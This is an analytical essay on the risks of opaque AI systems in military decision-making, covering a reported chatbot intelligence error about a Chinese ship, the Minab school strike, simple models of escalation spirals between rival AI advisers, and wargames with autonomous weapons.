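| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
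| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government | Unclear |
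| How officials came to notice the error | Unknown |

Some details changed as other outlets retold the story. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst discovered the error, but in the passages Slashdot quotes, the analyst wrote the report and other officials found the error. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claimed that the supposed nuclear parts were going to Iran. The Straits Times notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going.

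"Almost started a war" is one person's opinion and probably too strong. China's leaders would still have had to decide how to respond to a boarding, and they have shown restraint in a similar case. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China protested angrily but did not fight. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, especially if somebody had been killed, but it would still have taken several more decisions to start a war with China.

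The episode is also an imperfect test of whether leaders would act on machine advice. The accounts by Ynet, Schuler and The Maritime Executive mention officials and commanders, but no president or defence secretary. The chatbot also answered a factual question about cargo rather than recommending an action, and people decided what to do about the answer. Even so, the episode is the best public evidence that a modern army will send out aircraft because of a chatbot's mistake.

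### Was opacity to blame?

Officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the report and the intelligence behind it. They didn't need to trace how the chatbot's network arrived at "nuclear components", which nobody could have fully done. The analyst could have made the same check before sending the report.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found the story all too believable. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes this worse because "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see the underlying data. She seems right to blame both the analyst and the tool.

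A truthful explanation from the chatbot would probably have done little good on its own. An analyst who did not check the cargo might not have read the explanation, or might have removed it when reformatting the report. One sentence saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo could have helped much more, because every commander would have seen it. The report had a familiar format, so the commanders could not tell that there was a machine to question. No advance in interpretability research would have fixed this basic kind of opacity.

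The commanders could have been more suspicious even without that sentence. Very few merchant ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If 1 in 10,000 did, and a chatbot wrongly flagged 1 in 100 of the others, only about 1 per cent of the ships it flagged would be carrying them. The real figures are unknown, and the analyst presumably had some reason to look at this ship, which would make the claim more believable. But a surprising claim with such serious consequences should have been checked before the aircraft took off.

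Chinese commentary made a similar diagnosis. Global Times reported that many social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own poor analysis, and pointed to intelligence failures that didn't involve AI, including the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and the 1998 bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory. The newspaper has an obvious interest in embarrassing Washington, but the examples are real, and the Iraqi one led to a war. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University warned against putting speed before verification, and Tian Feng, formerly of the research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommended the old intelligence practice of checking information against several sources.

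Human checking worked in this case. The officials who stopped the operation seem to have had enough time to look at the evidence before anyone fired, unlike the leaders in the 2018 scenario. A cargo ship is slow, and boarding it can wait an hour. The officials could also compare the report with the intelligence as it was before the chatbot processed it.

One success doesn't show how often such checks fail. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. Close calls are also a biased sample of mistakes, because they include only those that somebody caught before they did damage.

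### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Keating reports more than 150 deaths, most of them children, and TechSpot reports 168. The strike was one of more than 1,000 that day, in a campaign that relied on Maven.

The likely cause was old data. According to preliminary findings reported by Air Force Times, Central Command created the target's coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school. People who asked whether a human had checked the target were still waiting for an official explanation.

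People disagree about whether AI deserves any of the blame for the strike on a school in Iran. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who hold humans responsible. The Decoder reports that John Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

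Both sides could be right. Out-of-date coordinates can lead to such a strike without any AI, but AI can also contribute without making an error, by finding targets faster than people can check them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If checking a target properly takes half an hour, checking a thousand takes 500 hours of work, which would occupy about 21 teams around the clock. This is an upper estimate, because planners may have checked many of the targets before the war. Still, an army that finds targets faster needs more people to check them, and Shanahan's account suggests that the United States had fewer. Palantir has since changed Maven to make it review the underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites.

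### The limits of a human in the loop

Governments usually respond to fears about military AI by promising to keep a human in the loop. Keating thinks they have in mind someone like Petrov, who doubted his computer in 1983. But in the case of the Chinese ship, many people were in the loop. One wrote the report, others believed it, and others prepared to board.

How much a human contributes depends partly on what the organisation asks for. Keating cites an investigation by the Israeli magazine *+972*, which found that soldiers in the early days of the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members, even though it was wrong in up to 10 per cent of cases. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike are probably wrong. In their account, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level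 of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a more sceptical operator would have made little difference, because the commanders had already decided how many errors to tolerate.

A head of government is further from the evidence than any of these people. The officials who prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship could go back to the intelligence about its manifest. A president would normally receive a finished assessment that had passed through several offices and looked the same whether a person or a chatbot had written it. Researchers tell participants in automation bias experiments when their advice comes from a machine, but a president may have to decide whether to go to war without knowing this.

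## How could two AI systems push each other's states towards war?

In a security dilemma, one government's precautions look to its rival like preparations for an attack, and the rival's response seems to confirm the first government's fears. If both governments rely on strategic AI, each system may treat the other side's precautions as signs of a coming attack and recommend more precautions in response, as EARS and AMAS do in the 2018 scenario.

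### A model of the spiral

Suppose that two rival states measure their readiness for war on a scale that starts at 0, for complete calm. Each has an AI system that recommends a level, and its leaders follow the advice. The system recommends a baseline of 10, because relations are tense, plus *k* times the rival's last level:

next level = 10 + *k* × the rival's last level

The number *k* measures how strongly a system reacts. If *k* is 0.8, a rise of 10 points on one side produces a rise of 8 on the other. The table shows each state's level when both start at 10 and their systems have the same *k*.

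| Round | *k* = 0.8 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 24 | 33 |
| 5 | 34 | 61 |
| 10 | 45 | 159 |
| 20 | 49 | 573 |

With *k* at 0.8, each increase is smaller than the one before, and both states settle at 50, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. For any *k* below 1, they settle at the baseline divided by 1 − *k*. With *k* at 1.1, each increase is bigger than the one before, and the levels grow without limit. Early in a crisis, it is hard to tell the two cases apart. After three rounds, the level is 24 in the first case and 33 in the second, and a busy staff could easily miss the difference.

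The two states can have different values of *k*. Their levels settle only if the product of the two values is less than 1. If one state's *k* is 0.9 and the other's is 1.2, the product is 1.08 and the spiral never stops, even though the first state's system looks restrained when its designers test it alone. Restraint by one state can be enough to stop the spiral. If one state's *k* is 1.1 and its rival cuts its own to 0.5, the first state settles at about 47 and the rival at about 33.

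Opacity matters here because neither government knows its own *k* or its rival's. Staff can't find *k* by inspecting a neural network, so they have to estimate it by feeding the system different reports of enemy readiness and recording how its advice changes. They can't run these tests on the rival's system. Testing their own is well worth doing, but the result might not hold in a crisis, because the system's reaction to enemy ships may depend on everything else in its input. Its *k* might be 0.7 in an exercise and 1.3 the morning after a ship has sunk.

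Small errors in *k* also matter more as *k* approaches 1. If an accident adds 5 points to both baselines, the final levels rise by 25 points when *k* is 0.8 and by 100 points when it is 0.95.

The model leaves out several limits on real readiness. A navy can't send out more ships than it has, crews get tired, and leaders can reject the advice or telephone each other. The model also gives no reason to think that machines have a higher *k* than generals, which a sceptic would most want to know.

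### The burglar and the seagull

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asks whether perfectly rational people could get into such a spiral. In his example, a man takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

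Schelling's first answer is, surprisingly, that the layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing. Suppose both men know how likely each is to shoot for no good reason. If that chance is high enough to justify shooting first, they shoot. If it isn't, both can see that, and neither has anything more to fear.

The spiral returns if fear makes each man a little more likely to shoot. It also returns between calm, rational governments that depend on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. On a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other, so a government that becomes more worried about an attack has good reason to require less evidence before it responds. It is then more likely to launch its forces because of a seagull, which gives its rival good reason to require less evidence too. Schelling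 calls this a "multiplier" system and finds that it is stable only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1, the same condition as in the model above.

China may already have made a choice of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), Johnson writes that Beijing fears its early-warning systems could not cope with a disarming American strike, and has therefore prioritized not missing a real attack. Unless the systems improve, this priority will lead to more false alarms.

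Schelling also saw why such a spiral would be hard to end by agreement. A government might understand exactly how its rival's radars work and still not know how long the rival's officers would wait to be sure, because that depends on their instructions, which satellites cannot observe. A government that relied on an opaque strategic AI could not fully describe its own standard of evidence to the other side even if it wanted to.

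### When does fear justify striking first?

The spiral becomes a war when one side decides that waiting is too dangerous. Let *F* be a country's loss if it strikes first, *S* its loss if the enemy strikes first, and *p* the probability that the enemy will attack. Peace costs nothing. Striking first costs *F* for certain, while waiting costs *p* × *S* on average. Striking first therefore looks better when

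*p* > *F* / *S*

In the earlier example, *F* was 60 and *S* was 100, so the threshold was 60 per cent.

Ellsberg (1960) calls this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. Schelling reaches an equivalent rule by comparing two mistakes. Attacking a rival who would have kept the peace lowers a government's payoff by 60, while waiting for a rival who then attacks lowers it by 40 compared with striking first. The government should therefore not attack unless the probability that its rival will attack is above 60 percent.

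The threshold changes what counts as a safe value of *k*. Suppose each system treats the rival's level of readiness as the percentage chance of an attack. With *k* at 0.8, both sides settle at 50 and remain in a tense peace. With *k* at 1.1, they pass the threshold of 60 in the fifth round. With *k* at 0.84, the levels still settle, but at 62.5, so war becomes the better choice for both sides in the nineteenth round. To stay at peace, the two governments would have to keep *k* below about 0.83, and nobody could measure it that precisely.

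Trachtenberg may be right that fear of surprise attack has never caused a war between great powers. If so, past leaders either kept *p* well below the threshold or didn't reason this way. A system that calculates expected losses would reason this way, and it might be given or learn the wrong numbers.

### A $23 million book about flies

Two simple programs produced a spiral like this in 2011. Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist, found two Amazon sellers asking enormous prices for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. According to Eisen, quoted in The Register (2011), a seller named profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

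Each rule made sense. Profnath wanted its price to be slightly lower than any other. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that Bordeebook probably didn't own the book. It would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a higher price to make a profit.

Together, the rules multiplied the price by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) each day. At that rate, a $50 book would cost more than $23 million in about eight weeks. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April before profnath noticed.

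Profnath's program never set a price above its competitor's, so its owner could have examined it carefully and found nothing wrong. The two programs' rules caused the spiral only in combination, and it continued because nobody was watching. Eisen worked out both rules from public prices, without seeing any code, so not every such failure can be blamed on opacity. But the rules were much easier to work out because each program followed only one and reacted to one number. A strategic AI would react to thousands of reports, many of them secret, and Eisen's method would not reveal its rule.

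### The flash crash and the five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and partly recovered within minutes. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their findings that September. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they traced the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. The trader used a program that set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

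This rule works well in a quiet market, where it prevents a big seller from overwhelming the buyers. But volume also rises in a panic. When other traders and their programs responded to the sales by trading more, the program sold faster, even as the price fell.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the pressure to sell then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The original program kept selling for another six minutes as the price rose. Its orders had helped to cause the crash, but they now did little harm because other traders were willing to buy again. *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' conclusion that a pause gives people time to reconsider and programs time to reset. By then the SEC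 had approved a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that the rule applied uniformly across US markets.

Johnson uses the flash crash as a warning about military AI, but also identifies the biggest difference between the two, which is that an exchange can stop all its traders at once. No authority above the United States and China could freeze both their forces, even for five seconds. A state that paused alone would have to trust its rival not to take advantage of the pause.

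Traders can also profit by buying shares that have become far too cheap, which helps stop a market crash. Nobody profits in the same way from calming two states that have become far too frightened, although a mediator may try. Mistakes are also easier to undo on a website or an exchange than in a crisis. Profnath only had to lower its price for bordeebook's program to follow.

But the comparison exaggerates the danger in another way, because the trading programs acted by themselves, thousands of times a minute. A strategic AI advises people, who need minutes to read its advice and hours to move a fleet. A spiral between two such systems can escalate only as fast as leaders act on the advice, unless a government connects its system directly to its forces, as China does in the 2018 scenario. Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because attack and defence there may already depend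 on automatic responses.

### Does deterrence require mind-reading?

Price and colleagues argue that governments need to understand an adversary's thinking to deter it, and that opaque systems make this impossible. Johnson's *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) similarly calls deterrence "intrinsically a psychological phenomenon".

To prevent an attack, a government has to keep its rival's estimate of *p* below the rival's first-strike threshold, *F*/*S*, and all three numbers are in the rival's head. Ellsberg, who was working on how the United States could deter the Soviet Union, warned that American estimates of these numbers could be badly wrong, that the numbers could change suddenly, and that Soviet leaders might act on impulse without calculating. If an AI system supplies the numbers, studying the leader's character will reveal less about them, though studying the system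 might reveal more to someone who has a copy.

Some deterrence requires little insight into the rival, because almost any leader, and almost any AI system built to serve one, will avoid an act that would certainly destroy the country's cities. Deterrence is harder when the stakes are smaller. For example, a government may have to guess how close its fleet can come to an island before the rival shoots, and a wrong guess about the rival's opaque AI adviser could lead to war.

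Schelling gives a reason to think that unpredictability can make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a state can create a risk of war that it doesn't fully control. Schelling imagines a "little black box" with a roulette wheel inside. Once a day the wheel spins, with a small chance of setting off total war, and the owner cannot switch it off until the Russians meet certain demands. The Russians can believe this threat even if they doubt that anyone would choose war, as long as they believe the box works.

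An opaque strategic AI is a little like this box. A rival who doesn't know what it might recommend has a reason to be careful. But the Russians in Schelling's story know the odds and exactly what will stop the wheel, while a state facing an opaque AI knows neither. It can't be sure that withdrawing its fleet will reduce the danger, so the threat gives it little reason to back down. Johnson warns that a system built to seek military advantage might misclassify a move to calm the crisis as preparation for an attack.

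### Are automated nuclear threats more believable?

The best evidence on this question comes from experiments with British citizens and politicians. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) asked participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, he threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon and keeps the decision to launch for himself. In another, he announces that an AI system will launch the weapon automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and Western intelligence confirms that the system is on.

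The idea has a precedent in Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on its territory. If it found them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Dead Hand was meant for retaliation, whereas Putin's system in the experiment protects a conquest.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the one that Putin controlled.

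| | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

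The first version of the experiment told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which made the automated threat sound especially firm. The researchers removed that sentence from later versions because a real system would probably have an override.

The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. They thought the automated threat was no more likely to lead to nuclear war, yet fewer of them were willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if an MP could point to a terrifying new machine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The finding also needs repeating, because nine per cent of 117 is only about ten people.

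*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same researchers, says that automation made Russia's threats more credible and made people more willing to back down. Automation did make the MPs, who are closest to the people who would decide, more willing to back down, but it did not make the threats more credible to them. The difference matters because a government deciding whether to automate its weapons would care more about frightening politicians than the public.

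The experiments tested automation, not opacity. Putin's system follows one public rule, and NATO can avoid the launch by keeping its missiles and aircraft away. That is much closer to Schelling's box than to a strategic AI whose own designers can't predict its advice. If uncertainty made the MPs cautious, an opaque system might frighten them more. But it might also frighten them into striking first, an option the experiments did not include.

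Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control, so fully automated launch does not seem close. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But a strategic AI would be used for planning and intelligence.

### Missiles set the pace

Sceptics of flash wars point out that a missile fired from one continent at another takes about half an hour to arrive, however fast the computers are at either end. They argue that leaders gain little by responding in seconds when they have minutes. Most of their forces would survive a small attack, and after a huge one they could only retaliate, which submarines can do the next day. In 1979 the officers at NORAD used the time to check other sensors, and they would have had just as long with a faster computer.

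This is largely right about missiles in flight, but less convincing about the hours before anyone fires, when each side's precautions can prompt more from the other until both believe war is coming. Some weapons also arrive much sooner. A missile launched near its target may take a few minutes, and a cyberattack on a satellite network may give no warning.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes a more indirect danger in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026). A state may fear losing a fast, AI-driven conventional war before its leaders can think about nuclear weapons. It might therefore decide in advance to launch its missiles on the first warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. The government would then have given up its own time to think, even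 though the missiles would be no faster. Horowitz sensibly adds that faster defeat might not change nuclear plans much, because they already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that time is short.

### Do secure forces remove the need to hurry?

Schelling gave the strongest reason for calm in 1960. He argued that a country needs nuclear forces it does not have to launch as soon as its warning systems signal an attack. If its submarines will survive any attack, it can wait to find out whether the alarm was false.

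Survivable forces make war less likely by raising the threshold, which went from 60 to 95 per cent in the earlier example. With the higher threshold, the spiral that settled at 62.5 would end in a tense peace. The spiral with *k* at 1.1 would still end in war, but in the eighth round instead of the fifth, leaving more time for someone to contact the other side.

Ellsberg shows that adding weapons can make war more tempting. Suppose the United States puts missiles in Europe that are slow to launch and easy to destroy. They would make an American first strike more effective, so Moscow would have more reason to expect one and would suffer more from it. But they would do little to protect against a Soviet first strike, which would destroy them on the ground. Both sides' thresholds for striking first would fall, even though the missiles were meant to strengthen deterrence.

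Horowitz thinks these forces will also determine how governments use AI. A state has little reason to put unreliable software in charge of anything nuclear if it trusts its submarines, but much more if it fears losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate, and thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may reflect its weakness in conventional forces.

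AI could weaken the forces this argument depends on. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might detect submarines as they pass through narrow seas. Horowitz is doubtful, because the launchers will have moved by the time an attacker has found them all and sent weapons to hit them. Tracking submarines would also take a vast number of quiet, long-lasting sensors that can communicate under water, and better software would not solve the problem of powering them. These objections seem persuasive for now. But leaders act on what they believe about their forces, so a strategic AI that wrongly reported the submarines as vulnerable could lower the threshold even if no one had found any of them.

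Another weakness is that submarines do not protect airfields. In a conventional war over Taiwan, American bases and Chinese ports would be open to attack, and whichever side struck first could gain a large advantage. The threshold for a conventional first strike might therefore stay near 60 per cent even if the nuclear threshold were 95 per cent. Secure forces make two frightened governments much less likely to begin with nuclear weapons, but they do less to prevent a conventional war that might later become nuclear.

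### Could better information calm a crisis?

AI might also slow the spiral. Much of the danger comes from mistaking precautions for preparations to attack, and a system that could tell them apart would have a lower *k*. Horowitz argues that software that detects missile launches sooner could give leaders more time to think. It might also identify false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds that looks like a launch.

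The most detailed version of this argument is in *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of two wargames that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. States bargain badly when they know little about each other, so if algorithms reduce uncertainty, they should support deterrence. Some of the 29 players, all of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security, also argued that because wars are rare, a system that has learned from the past should treat an extra spy plane as routine, not as the start of an invasion.

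Johnson is less hopeful. Better intelligence calms both sides only if both have it and trust it, and only if their intentions are peaceful, since an accurate picture of a rival preparing to attack would not reassure either side. The players' point also depends on how a system learned. A system trained on history would have seen few wars between great powers, but a system like the fictional EARS, which learned by fighting simulated wars against itself, would have seen almost nothing but war.

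CSIS tested its argument by putting the players in charge of a fictional country, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI, while the other knew only that Purple State had AI. Over three rounds, Purple State moved from pressure to limited strikes and then to a large conventional attack.

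The groups did not differ significantly in how they handled the opening crisis or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. CSIS overstates this result in concluding that it counts against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Purple State had AI in both versions, so the experiment compared known AI with unknown AI and did not test a crisis without AI. With so few players, it could have missed even a fairly large effect. The researchers had also decided Purple State's moves in advance, so no spiral could develop however the players behaved.

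One difference was statistically significant. After the large attack, players who knew about Purple State's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple State a way out. Those who didn't know hit harder, though without nuclear weapons. They argued that a decisive blow would end the crisis and make up for the information they couldn't get. Purple State was following a script, so the harder strikes had no consequences in the game, but a real rival's AI system would have processed them as new evidence.

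## What happened when people played wargames with autonomous systems?

In the CSIS games the enemy followed a script. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes an earlier game in which the two sides could react to each other. It ended with a Chinese missile attack on American and Japanese ships.

### RAND's war over the Senkaku Islands

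The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI and had a central decision-support system called Laoshi, Mandarin for "teacher", but people still crewed many of its vessels. The United States and Japan had people make the decisions and used uncrewed craft for much of the dangerous work.

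The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves in December 2020. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The Americans used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on it. China then only watched as the United States and Japan, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

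China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered and saw no point in it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the islands, the allies withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

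RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account emphasises two other causes: the Americans could not tell what China's AI was trying to do, and both sides found it easy to attack an uncrewed machine. It is hard to see speed as a cause in that account, because the important steps look like deliberate choices.

The one-ship blockade is the closest example in these games of a rival being unable to read an opaque system. But it puzzled the Americans without frightening them, whereas in the 2018 scenario each misreading makes a government more afraid. If China meant the blockade as a mild warning, the misunderstanding may have mattered mainly because the Americans missed the warning and China moved on to a harsher one. Laoshi was also not a real system in 2020, so a person presumably decided what it would recommend,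 and the game is evidence of how people react to a baffling order but not of how often a real system would give one.

### Who decides, and who is in the line of fire

Wong and colleagues distinguish between who makes the decisions and who is physically present in the fighting. When people decide and machines fight, escalation is less likely and mistakes do less harm, because someone can intervene and a lost drone gives little reason for revenge. Escalation is much more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, and mistakes then kill people. The allies were close to the first arrangement and China to the second, but the allies' restraint largely left China to choose when to escalate.

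Strategic AI is hard to place in this scheme. In the scenario by Price and colleagues, people formally make the decisions, but a leader who never rejects the system's advice does little to check it. Whether such a government belongs with the allies or with China in RAND's wargame depends on how often its leaders reject that advice.

Some experimental evidence supports the part about physical presence. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, describes in War on the Rocks an "experimental wargame", in which some teams play a control version and others play the same crisis with one detail changed. Here the detail was whether the aircraft the enemy shot down was a drone or had a crew. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that 28 people with military experience played in seven teams. All three teams that lost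 a four-person crew approved strikes on the enemy's forces, and two also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the bodies. The teams that lost a drone were much more restrained, and often rather flippant about the loss.

Seven teams is a very small sample. If three of them had been more aggressive than the rest, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group one time in 35. The result is still plausible and is compatible with what happened in RAND's game. A government may tolerate the loss of one drone, but that may lead its rival to attack drones more freely, and several such attacks can together become a reason to kill people.

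### Two games about machines at sea

In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held an exercise to test possible safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran it. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, published by the charity Founders Pledge, includes an account by a participant from the charity, which helped pay for the project. The exercise brought together current and former senior US officials, high-ranking officers, academics and experts from leading AI companies. In the scenario, set in 2030, China held live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and the United States sent forces to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed craft in the area. Groups of players considered how the crisis might unfold depending on which rules the two countries had put in place beforehand.

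The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused or broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. This favourable verdict deserves some caution, because Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the exercise, had also drafted the rules. Shugart's report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), warns that either side might still set the rules aside in a full-blown crisis, because uncrewed craft offer a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to act forcefully with less risk.

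The report also says that a rival can't easily verify whether a craft is acting autonomously or under remote control. In RAND's game, players changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve, but this can't deter an enemy who can't see the change. That may be why China did nothing when the allies put their missile defences on automatic.

The largest of these games had 214 national security experts in 48 teams. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares their choices with those of language models. The players were senior American officials advising the president. According to their briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), Chinese militia boats near Taiwan had crowded a damaged American destroyer and fired light weapons at a helicopter coming to help the ship. The commander of the carrier group wanted to switch on an AI system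 that linked all the ships' defences and could fire with or without human approval. The system had passed its tests, but nobody had used it in a crisis.

The researchers randomly told teams that the system's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot of training or little. In the second move, the president used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to China, which was randomly assigned to want either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

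China's posture affected the players' choices, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect. The first result is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that officials pay attention to what the other side does after an accident. It is a little worrying that they recommended much the same things for an accurate weapon as for an inaccurate one. But if the teams were evenly divided, only about 24 received each description. The two groups would then have had to differ by more than 25 percentage points on a typical choice for the difference to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

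A later Hoover game, held in Washington in autumn 2025, also concerned a weapon, an AI-enabled defensive system that made a crisis spin out of control. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) recalls playing a senior Chinese general alongside political staffers and China specialists.

Schneider's most relevant finding may come from games without AI. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider describes players on the brink of nuclear war who had no clear way to calm the crisis or win. They received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command systems. The game materials included a warning that nobody knew how much it would disable or for how long, but the players "wished away the uncertainty", and their overconfidence made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to use the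 weapon. Even if a strategic AI reported its uncertainty accurately, a desperate leader could therefore ignore it in the same way.

### Did anyone play with a strategic adviser?

On 27 April 2024, students at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, tested Ba's Maze, a game about a nuclear crisis between the United States and China. One team played America's National Security Council and another played China's Central Military Commission. One aim was to learn whether AI helps leaders make decisions in a crisis.

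Valle, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *After-Action Report* that the American team universally distrusted and disregarded the AI tool's advice. They later admit that the organisers never supplied an AI tool, so the game could not show whether one would be useful. Presumably the players ignored messages that the organisers attributed to an AI. This is weak evidence that leaders would ignore a real AI tool, particularly one that had often been right before.

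The students also observed that the American team's belief that China had an advanced AI system seriously influenced what the team did, more than its own supposed adviser did. Something similar happened in the opening round of the CSIS games, before any shots were fired. Players who knew their rival's AI capabilities chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times among those who didn't know. Players who didn't know preferred medium-strength moves that would test the rival, which made up 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 36 per cent among those who knew. This pattern is only suggestive, because the average severity of the two groups' responses did not differ significantly.

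Both groups also wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors, although they recognised that the rival's warning software might misclassify them as preparations to attack. CSIS reports that no security dilemma emerged, because players in both groups looked for diplomatic ways out. But the rival was scripted and had no way to react to the extra surveillance.

| Game | AI in play | What the designers varied | What it can show about opaque advice |
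|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, East Asia | Laoshi and many autonomous weapons | Nothing | How players reacted to one strange AI decision |
| Lin-Greenberg's shootdown | A drone | Whether the aircraft had a crew | Nothing |
| CNAS and Hoover, Spratly Islands | Uncrewed ships and aircraft | Safety rules | Nothing |
| Hoover, Taiwan | A ship-defence system | Its accuracy, crew training and China's posture | Nothing directly |
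| Ba's Maze | An adviser in name only | Nothing | Very little |
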